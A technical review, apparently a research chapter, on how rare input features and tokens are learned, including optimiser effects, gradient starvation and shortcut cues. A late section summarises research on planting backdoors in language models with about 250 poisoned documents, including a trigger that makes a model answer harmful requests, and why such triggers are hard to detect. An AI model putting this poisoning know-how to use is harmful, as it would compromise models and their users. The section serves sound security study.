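
A feature's weight depends on coverage and training time only through their product. A feature that appears in one example in ten therefore takes ten times as long to reach a given weight as one with full coverage, such as a weekday coded as +1 or −1. The model needs a training time of about 21 to give the correct label a probability of 0.95 at full coverage, and about 209 at 10% coverage. For the 20 Welsh reviews among 10,000, it needs about 10,500.

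The linear rule for the central experiment compares n_s² with d²/m. The division by m is largely an effect of coverage, the share of examples in which a given type appears. In setting A, a given frequent type appears in only about 15% of the examples, while a given sparse type appears in 50%.

### When another feature has already explained the example

The remaining error r depends on everything else in the example. Suppose the 20 Welsh reviews also contain the word "Friday", and the weekday predicts the label throughout the training set. The model learns to use the weekday from all 10,000 reviews. Once the weekday has raised the score to 5, the remaining error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so the weight on "is in Welsh" grows about 75 times more slowly than at the start.

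The table compares this case with one in which the Welsh reviews carry no weekday, so that only their language predicts the label.

| Training time | Weight on the weekday | Weight on "is in Welsh", no weekday in those reviews | Weight on "is in Welsh", weekday present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 5.0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 76,200 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 0.02 |

Two models saw the same 20 Welsh reviews equally often, but the reviews included weekdays for only one of them. At the later time, the model trained without weekdays in these reviews gives a new Welsh review a 99.3% chance of being positive. The model trained with them gives a new Welsh review that has no weekday a 50.6% chance, which is almost a guess.

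Even unlimited training wouldn't close this gap. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the minimum-norm solution, which puts no weight on Welsh when the weekday is present. Classifying the other 9,980 reviews already requires a large weight on the weekday, and that weight also classifies the Welsh reviews.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this kind of competition between features *gradient starvation* in 2018. As Hermann and colleagues describe it, a model trained on cross-entropy loss learns some predictive features but misses other relevant ones.

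The model learns much more about the rare feature if the common feature predicts the wrong label for the rare examples. Suppose the Welsh reviews are positive but all say "Monday". Learning the weekday then pushes their scores towards −5, where the remaining error is 0.993 and the gradient on "is in Welsh" is almost twice its starting size. The weight keeps growing until it can outweigh the weekday in those reviews. Twenty examples can therefore teach the model a rare feature if the common feature predicts their labels wrongly or not at all. The central experiment has no such examples, because both token rules always give the right label.

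### Why Adam depends less on coverage

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second to scale each step. If low coverage makes every gradient for a weight 500 times smaller, the numerator and denominator both shrink 500-fold and the step stays the same size. Without the averaging, Adam reduces to *sign descent*, which moves every parameter by a fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the loss.

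The cancellation is exact only if each step uses the whole training set. With small batches, a rare feature is missing from most of them, and this lowers its average gradient more than it lowers the root of its average squared gradient. For batches of b examples and a fixed remaining error, its average step is about

1/√(1 + (1 − p)/(p × b))

of the step for a feature with a steady gradient. For the Welsh reviews and a batch size of 100, this is 0.41. Adam would thus cut the disadvantage from 500-fold to about 2.4-fold. With one example per batch, the disadvantage would still be more than 20-fold.

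Sign descent also changes the competition between features, because its steps don't shrink as the remaining error falls. The weights on the weekday and on Welsh would grow at the same speed. In a token-counting model of the central experiment, every predictive type would end up with a weight of the same size, so the sparse tokens would contribute n_s and the frequent tokens d. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that leads to the same answer for full Adam. On separable data, a linear model trained with Adam approaches the solution with the smallest maximum weight instead of the minimum-norm one.

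The setting (1, 17, 3, 20), which has one sparse copy and a frequent-token margin of three, can test this. The token-counting model follows the sparse token when trained with gradient descent, but it should follow the frequent tokens by three to one when trained with Adam. Training the small transformer with each optimiser would show whether the optimiser alone can change which token the transformer follows.

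The prediction assumes that irrelevant tokens are perfectly balanced between the classes. In a real sample, some irrelevant token will occur slightly more often under one label by chance. Sign descent will at first give it as large a step as it gives the sparse token, so this optimiser can help accidental features as well as rare, useful ones.

### Rare words in language models

The strongest evidence that gradient descent learns rare tokens more slowly comes from the tokens a model has to predict. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text. They grouped the next tokens by frequency, with each group making up about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, whereas Adam improved on all of them.

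Rare words might also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to their frequency. To isolate the effect of frequency, Kunstner and colleagues trained a convolutional network on an imbalanced version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They kept the 10 original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. The new images were copies of existing ones with a "barcode" in the corner. Gradient descent and Adam both reduced the loss to zero on the original data. On the modified data, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which accounted for half the images, while Adam made progress on both the rare and the original classes.

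The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a linear model. It also appeared when each step used the entire training set, so it can't be caused by small batches missing rare classes. Giving the rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD's performance, as expected if their small gradients were the problem.

In a simplified model where every class has its own input feature, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on a class with frequency π falls as 1/(π × t) under gradient descent with very small steps. The formula for w above implies the same rate, since exp(w) eventually grows like p × t. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on π.

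They also describe an exception in which gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast. This happens when all the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they share almost no features. Gradient descent can then learn each example from features unique to it, so the number of other examples with the same label no longer matters.

These experiments vary the frequency of the *labels*, not of *input* tokens such as a telltale word. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025), comes closer to showing what happens when an input token is rare. It analyses a linear model that predicts the next token from the current one, using squared loss. Each input is a single token, so two input features never occur together and cannot compete, which isolates the effect of coverage.

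Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the weights for token k by (1 − ηπ_k), where η is the step size and π_k is the token's frequency. The most common token limits the step size, because too large a step would make its weights unstable. By Zipf's law, the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. The weights for the thousandth most common token therefore change about a thousandth as fast, relative to their error, as those for the most common one.

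Kunstner and Bach derive that, for a vocabulary of size d, gradient descent needs on the order of d^(1 − ε) steps to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value. Reducing it to 10% therefore takes on the order of d^0.9 steps, while sign descent needs only about √d. They estimate that sign descent needs 100 times fewer steps for vocabularies of the size used in practice, and their predictions closely matched results on web text with 32,000 token types.

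Sign descent's advantage over gradient descent depends on how quickly token frequencies fall from the most common token to the rarest. If the kth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k², a few common tokens account for most of the loss. Gradient descent then works well at every vocabulary size, and sign descent scales worse.

Researchers disagree about how much of Adam's advantage in real language models comes from rare tokens. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) finds that the gap persists regardless of vocabulary size or how token frequencies are distributed. In one experiment, which trained a vision transformer on an imbalanced version of ImageNet, SGD was only about 3% slower than Adam and had lower loss for most of training. Kunstner and colleagues had found a clear advantage for Adam on this kind of data.

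*Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) supports the role of imbalance with a small theoretical model, but cites evidence that carefully tuned SGD can perform similarly to Adam with small batches. It also mentions a rival explanation for Adam's advantage, studied in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), that SGD can't sustain large effective learning rates. These findings weaken the claim that rare tokens are the main reason to use Adam, but they don't contradict the narrower point that low coverage reduces a feature's gradient.

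### Optimisers and the choice between two features

Faster progress on rare tokens doesn't necessarily change which of two competing features a network uses. *The Rich and the Simple* addresses this choice directly, though its features differ mainly in complexity. (Its lead author also led the central experiment.)

The theoretical part uses a two-layer ReLU network and points with two informative coordinates. The negative examples form one cluster and the positive examples form two, one above and one below the middle of the second coordinate. A straight line based on the first coordinate alone separates the classes quite well, but the best boundary bends and uses both coordinates. The paper proves that gradient descent with very small steps learns only the first coordinate, while sign descent learns both. In the main simulation, Adam's accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

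The differences were larger in several experiments that included a misleading cue.

| Data and misleading cue | Network | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, coloured patch in the corner | two-layer network | accuracy with the patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Cars and trucks, digit above them matches the label 99% of the time | ResNet-18 | worst-group accuracy | 0.0% | 0.2% |
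| The same, with a 95% match | ResNet-18 | worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds, background | pretrained ResNet-50 | worst-group accuracy | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour of celebrities), gender | pretrained ResNet-50 | worst-group accuracy | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI, negation words | BERT | worst-group accuracy | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments, mentions of demographic groups | BERT | worst-group accuracy | 43.7% | 69.6% |

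In the two rows with cars and trucks, the digit is misleading in 1% of the training images in one row and 5% in the other. Increasing the share from 1% to 5% raised worst-group accuracy from 0.2% to 14.2% with Adam, but barely improved it with SGD. This fits the argument about remaining error, because the images with a misleading digit are the ones that still produce a large gradient after the network has learned the digit.

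The networks had learned more about the vehicles than these scores reflect. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy in the 95% case rose to 71% for SGD and 85% for Adam. Adam therefore improved the internal features as well as the network's use of them.

BERT, the only transformer in the table, shows a large advantage for Adam, but the comparison may be unfair to SGD. The researchers tried two learning rates for Adam on the text data and only one for SGD. SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was also much lower (73% versus 84%), so poor overall training may explain part of its weak worst-group score. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences between Adam and SGD are smaller than the variation between runs.

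In an experiment with Boolean features, a three-layer network learned the simple, misleading feature early with both SGD and Adam. With SGD, it then gradually learned some of the complex feature but retained the simple one, whereas with Adam it soon replaced most of the simple feature with the complex one. No one has tested whether a network trained with Adam would also switch to a feature that is rare but just as simple as its competitor.

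### How strongly a network represents a rare feature

A network can use a rare feature perfectly even when that feature accounts for little of its internal activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained MLPs to compute several independent features of an input, each through a separate output. Two were easy features that required reading only one input bit, and two were hard features that were each the parity of four bits. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%.

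Across 32 training runs, the networks learned all four features perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. Among equally difficult features, the rarer ones explained less. They suggest that more common features receive more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier.

Part of this difference may arise because a feature's variance depends on its frequency. A feature present with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. If both features shifted the hidden layer by the same amount when present, the rare one would still explain only 36% as much variation. Showing that training itself favours common features would require comparing the size of the shifts or measuring them on balanced test data.

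The design also removes the competition described earlier. Each feature has its own output and error, so learning a common feature doesn't reduce the error the network uses to learn a rare one. Learning the common feature can reduce that error when both features predict the same label.

In their transformer experiments, Lampinen and colleagues varied properties of the features other than frequency. In the encoder, which reads the input, features that involved more tokens generally accounted for more of the variation in the representations. In the decoder, which produces the answers, features that the model had to report earlier accounted for more of it. These results make it plausible that frequency also affects a transformer's representations, but the direct evidence comes from MLPs.

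The choice of optimiser made less difference in these experiments than *The Rich and the Simple* might suggest. Without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, every optimiser tested left a similarly large gap between easy and hard features. With moderate dropout, Adam eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard features, while SGD still favoured the easy ones.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, explains why these imbalances matter to anyone inspecting a network. In one MLP, an easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and a hard feature only about 5%, although the network computed both perfectly. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. The follow-up reports similar biases in transformers and convolutional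 networks.

A weak representation can still control the output. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues shifted an MLP's hidden layer along the direction of the hard feature, which reversed its answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the easy one. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift than reversing those about the easy feature. In the central experiment, a researcher looking only for strong patterns of activity might therefore overlook a token that the network could still use.

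Older work found that rare tokens generally influence other tokens' representations more than frequent tokens do, which might seem to contradict the idea that rare features are at a disadvantage. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found this in six-layer transformers trained to translate, to predict the next word or to fill in masked words. They measured a token's influence by preventing other tokens from attending to it at one layer and checking how much those tokens' representations changed. The difference between rare and frequent tokens was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the next-word model, but absent from the lower layers of the model that filled in masked words.

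The two findings concern different stages of training. Low coverage slows the learning of a token's weights, whereas Voita and colleagues measured influence after training on millions of sentences. A rare word such as "glacier" is also much more informative about its sentence than "the", so attending to it is useful to a well-trained model. Some of the influence was probably excessive, however, because the extreme cases disappeared when the researchers randomly replaced 10% of the input tokens during training. They attribute these cases to overfitting.

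### Frequency, predictive power and availability

A researcher could weaken the sparse token in a dataset like the central experiment's in three ways. Leaving it out of half the examples would reduce its coverage, using the wrong class's token in a tenth of the examples would reduce its predictive power, and using one copy instead of three would reduce its availability. Vasudeva and colleagues varied only the number of copies, so that experiment can't show how much of one property would make up for a loss of another.

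Hermann and colleagues measured the trade-off between availability and predictive power with coverage held constant. They generated 3,200 training examples, each a list of 100 numbers that combined two hidden features. The "core" feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the "shortcut" feature less often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its part of the input by a constant. Even an ideal classifier would partly rely on the shortcut, so they compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data.

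Availability could outweigh predictive power. When a shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, nonlinear MLPs relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and nearly absent in linear models.

A theory of wide two-layer ReLU networks predicts that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's size in the input and μ measures how far apart the two classes are on that feature. A predictive power of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, 85% to 1.04, and 60% to 0.25. An 85% predictive shortcut therefore needs to be only about 1.24 times as large as a 90% predictive core feature for the network to favor it, while a 60% predictive shortcut must be about five times as large.

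These thresholds show the direction of the preference but not its strength, which could be tiny near a threshold. The proof also relies on several approximations, including the assumption that there is very little spread within each class.

Hermann and colleagues' linear models show almost no bias, whereas the token-counting model, which is also linear, strongly favours a token with more copies. This difference comes from the data. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlap, so a linear model has a single best boundary and will find it with enough training, whatever the scale of the features. In the central experiment, many boundaries classify every example correctly, and the size of each feature affects which one gradient descent reaches.

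Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, while how well the background predicted it varied. The network relied on the background more than its predictive power justified. When they made the bird larger, or removed patches or colour from the background, the network correctly classified more birds on the wrong background.

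Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, varied frequency instead. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. As in the analysis of spectral bias, each component of the learned function has an eigenvalue that sets its learning speed. Their theory covers linear networks trained on clustered data, where a shortcut corresponds to clusters that contain most of the examples. Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

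Cluster size can still matter after training has finished. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin and all have the same variance σ², the final weight for a cluster containing a share π of the examples is

π/(σ² + π)

Suppose two large clusters each contain 45% of the examples and two small ones each contain 5%. If the variance within each cluster is 1, the direction of a large cluster gets a weight of 0.31 and that of a small cluster 0.048, a ratio of about 6.5. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, a ratio of only 1.2. Frequency has a lasting effect when the examples within each cluster vary a lot, but almost none when they are nearly identical.

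This formula applies to squared loss. Logistic loss also favours large margins, a preference that earlier work had identified as a main cause of shortcut learning. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on the size of the outputs removes this preference, but the resulting boundary is the same as under squared loss, so the bias towards large clusters remains.

They also tested pretrained ResNet-18 models on Waterbirds and CelebA. They measured the availability of a set of labels by how closely it matched the components that the network learns fastest. The shortcut labels had less predictive power than the true labels but greater availability. However, Lim and colleagues had found these shortcut labels by inspecting the networks' predictions, so some agreement with what the networks learn easily was likely. A cleaner test used a two-layer ReLU network and digits with a patch in the corner.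 The patch's availability rose as they enlarged it from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels.

"Availability" means slightly different things in the two papers. Hermann and colleagues control it by changing a feature's form within each input, and both of their features appear in every example. In Lim and colleagues' measure, a feature can also become more available by appearing in more examples. A comparison using this measure can't separate the effect of a patch's size from that of its frequency unless the experimenter holds one of them fixed, as the patch experiment did.

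## Cues that appear in only a handful of training examples

The central experiment has no very rare tokens. In setting A, even a single frequent type occurs about 156 times in the 1,000 training examples. In a large collection of real text, most word types occur only a few times. Experiments on images and text have found cases where a cue in very few training examples completely changes a network's answers, although a network might be expected to ignore such cues because they get few updates during training.

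### Words that predict the label by chance

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and a word unrelated to sentiment appears in five of them. The chance that all five are positive is 1/32, as is the chance that all five are negative, so the chance that they all share a label is 1/16. Among 10,000 such words, about 625 will predict the label perfectly in the training data.

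| Reviews containing the word | Chance that all are in one class | Expected number among 10,000 such words | Expected number with at least 80% in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 625 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 20 | 1,094 |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | 0.02 | 118 |

Few words that appear in at least 20 reviews are perfect predictors. Collecting more reviews doesn't eliminate rare words that predict perfectly, because new reviews also introduce new rare words.

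Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, derive a related formula. They call an uninformative token spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two classes exceeds a threshold γ. In a dataset of D tokens, suppose there are V uninformative token types, each of which fills a given position with probability at most p. The expected number of spurious tokens is then at least

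V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that falls below the point x standard deviations above the mean. For a token with probability p that occurs n times, σ is roughly 1/√n, so rarer tokens are more likely to pass the threshold.

The bound is very loose. For 10,000 types that each occur 25 times, with the threshold set at twice as many occurrences in positive reviews as in negative ones, the formula guarantees about 3 spurious tokens, but a direct count gives about 540. Most of the difference arises because the proof replaces the variance with a value four times smaller. The formula also covers only one of the two labels. Its normal approximation fails for tokens that occur only a handful of times, so the count in the table is a better guide for those.

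A chance correlation matters only if the classifier uses it. Naive Bayes, an older linear method, always does, because it sets each word's weight to this same log ratio. Kuleshov and colleagues assume that neural networks also use chance correlations, and they offer indirect evidence. When they replaced about 10% of the words in Yelp reviews with near-synonyms chosen to mislead an LSTM, its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 33.2%. Random changes reduced it only to 94.5%.

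They attribute this weakness to chance correlations, but their own results suggest that rare tokens can't be the whole explanation. The same method was even more damaging on DNA, where it cut an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%. DNA has only four symbols, none of them rare, although the network may have relied on rare combinations.

*Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2023) counted label-linked words in a real dataset of 238,766 pairs of Chinese questions, labelled by whether the two questions match. Of the dataset's 58,230 different words, 27% occurred at least three times and had at least 80% of their examples under one label. The word for "float", for instance, appeared in five pairs, none of which matched. Although such words can be individually rare, 41% of the training pairs contained at least one.

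Chance can't have produced all of these links. About 58% of the pairs matched, so chance alone should have tied more words to "match" than to "no match", by about three to one for words that appear in five pairs. Instead, 4,721 words were tied to "match" and 11,145 to "no match". A likely reason is that an unusual word in only one of the two questions is real evidence that they differ.

The same paper fine-tuned BERT and two similar models on these pairs and estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction. When a test pair contained label-linked words, one of them was among the four largest contributors about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third, well above the rate for randomly chosen words. This shows that the models use label-linked words, but not whether they use the accidental links as much as the real ones. A cleaner test requires a cue unrelated to the task,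 which experimenters can guarantee only by adding the cue themselves.

### Planted patterns in images

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, recount a case in which a face-recognition training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The resulting classifier gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any image with a pink background.

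To study rare cues under controlled conditions, researchers added an artificial pattern to training images of one class, altering between zero and several thousand images. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. Some patterns were small and confined to one area, and others were random noise across the whole image.

They measured the result with a *spurious score*, which is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the network's probability for the target class by more than a set threshold. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes.

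With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three altered images than with none, on all three datasets and for both target classes. In some cases, a single altered image out of 60,000 raised the score well above the baseline.

Patterns spread over the whole image generally had a stronger effect than small ones. But a pattern that covers every pixel can also change the input by a larger total amount, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading. The result could equally be due to availability, which made models more likely to rely on the larger shape in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

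Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed across the trained models, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues then added the pattern to every test image outside the target class. Even networks that had never seen the pattern were less accurate on these images, especially with strong noise, and accuracy dropped much further once training included about 10 to 100 altered images.

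It takes fewer examples to change the score than to change accuracy, because the score requires only a modest rise in probability. If the pattern raises the probability of "airplane" from 0.02 to 0.2 in a picture of a ship, the image counts towards the score, but the network may still answer "ship". One to three examples were therefore enough for the networks to learn something about the pattern, but not necessarily for the pattern to determine their answers.

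The few altered training images probably had an effect because they kept producing large errors until the network learned to use the pattern. The object in each image already predicts the label, which should leave little error to learn from, but strong noise can hide the object. Networks trained without the pattern often misclassified images that contained it. The positive Welsh reviews that all say "Monday" are the same situation.

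Yang and colleagues offer a different account, based on linear regression with squared loss. In their model, reliance on the pattern jumps almost as soon as the share of altered examples rises above zero, if the pattern is large compared with the random variation along the same direction. Lim and colleagues' formula for clusters behaves similarly. With a variance σ² of 0.0001, a cluster containing only 0.1% of the examples still gets a weight of 0.91.

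Researchers also tested natural backgrounds, because artificial noise is an unusually distinctive cue. They removed every training image with a particular context, such as autumn, and then restored a few that all showed the same type of object. In five of nine trials, restoring ten images, less than 0.02% of the dataset, significantly increased how often a pretrained ResNet-50 gave that object's label to other objects in the same context. Natural cues can therefore have an effect even when they appear in very few training images, but less reliably than a strong artificial pattern.

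### One added token in fine-tuned language models

A text classifier can also come to depend on a single added token, although the clearest demonstration used a token with high coverage. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In one experiment, they added one date to every training example of one class, then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, whatever their true label.

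| Training data | Reviews labelled class 0 | Reviews labelled class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date added to class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date added to class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The date determined almost every prediction. It is sparse in the same sense as the telltale token in the central experiment. Other versions of the experiment added it to 25%, 50% or 75% of the class, which is still far more than a handful of examples.

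The result also shows that one copy of a token can outweigh the rest of a review. In the central experiment, by contrast, the network followed the frequent tokens whenever the input had only one copy of the sparse token. Those frequent tokens predicted the label perfectly, with a large majority in every input. The words of a real review predict the label less consistently, so a token that always predicts it correctly has a greater advantage over them.

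Mateos Salles and colleagues also report that models with larger LoRA matrices relied more on a single added token, but less on added tokens when there were many more of them. The second finding is hard to interpret because they measured reliance by how much accuracy improved when the added tokens pointed to the correct label. A model that labels 95% of ordinary reviews correctly can gain at most five percentage points, however strongly it relies on the tokens. A smaller gain may therefore mean only that the model makes fewer mistakes without them.

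In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) describe RegText, a method designed to make public text useless for training. RegText picks out low-frequency words that are strongly linked to a label and inserts them into most of the training examples. GPT-4o and Llama models fine-tuned on the altered text had lower test accuracy than they did without fine-tuning. Because the inserted words were rare in the original data but common in the altered data, the result doesn't show what a model learns from a few occurrences.

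Java and colleagues argue that low-frequency words make good cues because they have a larger effect on the gradient. This seems to contradict the finding that low coverage slows learning. Their evidence is that, in an LSTM, the total gradient for a word fell as its frequency rose. But a common word such as "movie" appears under both labels, so its updates go in opposite directions and mostly cancel. A small total for common words doesn't mean that the network learns rare ones faster.

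### A few hundred documents among billions of tokens

The strongest evidence that language models can learn from a very rare cue comes from security research. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor during pretraining. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text to make the models produce meaningless text after the cue.

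The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. But they contained about 420,000 tokens in total, so each document gave the model many more chances to learn than a single labelled review would.

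Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed *percentage* of the data. The formula for the weight of a rare feature suggests why the number of examples might matter instead. The weight depends on coverage times training time. Suppose k of N training examples contain the cue and the model reads each example once, in batches of b examples with a learning rate of η. Then

coverage × training time = (k/N) × (η × N/b) = ηk/b

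The dataset size N cancels out because adding ordinary data lowers the cue's coverage but lengthens training by the same factor. This is only a rough guide to real language models, which have many layers, usually train with Adam, and may use batch sizes and learning rates that vary with model size.

The calculation also assumes that no other feature explains the planted examples. That is reasonable here, because nothing in ordinary text would lead a model to predict meaningless text. It is much less reasonable for a word that appears in five positive reviews by chance, because the rest of each review usually predicts the label already. The 250 documents therefore don't show that a language model learns every accidental correlation that occurs the same number of times.

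The number of planted examples still mattered most when Souly and colleagues changed the behaviour and the stage of training. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a cue. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a cue was present. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many planted examples were needed. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

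The model needed more planted examples in total when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on planted data, and a batch produces only one step no matter how many planted examples it contains.

Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. This wouldn't happen in a linear model, where examples without a feature leave its weight unchanged, but in a transformer, ordinary examples change parameters that the backdoor also depends on. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and earlier studies disagree about this. Their experiments also don't establish that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant in models with far more than 13 billion parameters.

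### Why models also favour common words

Other evidence suggests that language classifiers rely mostly on *common* cues. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, ranked the words of each training set by their *local mutual information* with each label:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y|w)/p(y))

The logarithm measures how much more likely label y is when word w is present. The factor in front of it, p(w, y), measures how often the word and the label occur together, so the ranking favours common words. In a dataset with two equally common labels, a word that occurs 1,000 times, 60% of them under one label, scores about 32 times as high as a word that occurs five times, always under one label.

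Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and on FEVER, a task in which the model checks a claim against evidence. For each training example, they used a gradient-based method to find the word that contributed most to the prediction. This word came from the top 5% of the ranking in 25.3% of MNLI examples and 10.8% of FEVER examples. The top of the ranking is mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation. They conclude that models concentrate on these words and learn the rest of the distribution poorly.

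The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the paper doesn't report how often a word picked at random would come from the top of the ranking. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the most common 5% of a 100,000-word vocabulary make up about 75% of running text. The top of the ranking makes up a smaller share because it leaves out common words with no link to a label, but a random word might still come from it a quarter of the time.

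A separate experiment in the same paper shows that a much less common cue can determine a model's predictions. Du and colleagues added an unusual punctuation mark to 10% of the MNLI training examples labelled "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other. If the three labels are equally common, this is about 3% of the training set, or 13,000 examples. They then added the mark to every example in a difficult test set. The model, a smaller version of BERT, labelled all of them "entailment", so its accuracy was 100% on the examples where this was correct and 0% on the others.

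These results are compatible because they measure different things. A count of the most influential words across a dataset weights each cue by how often it appears. The word "not" can rank highly because it moderately affects many inputs. An unusual mark that appears in almost no ordinary text can't rank highly, even if it reverses the prediction every time. Common cues can therefore dominate a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs while a rare cue determines the prediction on the few inputs that contain it.

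Low coverage also doesn't limit how large a cue's weight can eventually become. A common word that appears under several labels, such as "not", tends to settle at a moderate weight because a larger one would cause errors. A cue that always appears under one label has no counterexamples, so its weight can keep growing.

### What average accuracy leaves out

If a share q of the test inputs contains a cue, then

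average accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the cue + q × accuracy with the cue

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of ordinary reviews, but a rare word that appears in 5 of 10,000 test reviews makes it wrong every time. Its average accuracy is 89.955% instead of 90%. Accuracy on a test set of that size typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points depending on which reviews are sampled, nearly seven times as much as the drop.

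Du and colleagues' unusual mark also had little effect on ordinary test accuracy. The model trained with it scored 81.96% on the ordinary MNLI test data, compared with 82.37% for the model trained without it. With 9,815 test examples, random variation alone would produce a difference of about this size. Someone who saw only these scores would not have known that the model would answer "entailment" whenever it saw the mark.

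Splitting the test set into groups helps only if someone already knows which cue to group by. Worst-group accuracy reveals the effect of the background in Waterbirds because researchers labelled the backgrounds. For an accidental cue, the relevant group may contain only one or two test examples, or none.

Averages of a network's internal activity can also miss rare cues. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that added tokens concentrated attention, and they suggest suspecting a dataset if attention is consistently more concentrated for one class than for the other. In their training data, the tokens appeared in a large share of one class. A cue in five examples out of 10,000 would hardly change the average for its class.

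The most direct test is to add a candidate cue to inputs with different labels and count how many predictions change, as in the spurious score. Testing every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary on 100 inputs would take 5 million predictions, which is manageable for a small classifier. Words with a real connection to the label would also change predictions, so a person would still have to judge which effects are legitimate.

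An exhaustive search becomes impractical when the cue is a phrase, because testing every ordered pair of words from the same vocabulary would take 250 billion predictions. Finding phrases similar to the cue may not help narrow the search. When Souly and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models such a phrase, the models mostly behaved as if there were no cue.

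## Training changes that reduce dependence on a single token

In the central experiment, no training example has a sparse token that points to the wrong label, so training never penalises a network for relying on that token. The most direct remedy is to add *conflicting examples*, which keep their label and frequent tokens but contain the other class's sparse token. The token-counting model predicts that even a small share of these will eventually make the frequent tokens dominant, but that this can take a very long time.

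### Where training ends up

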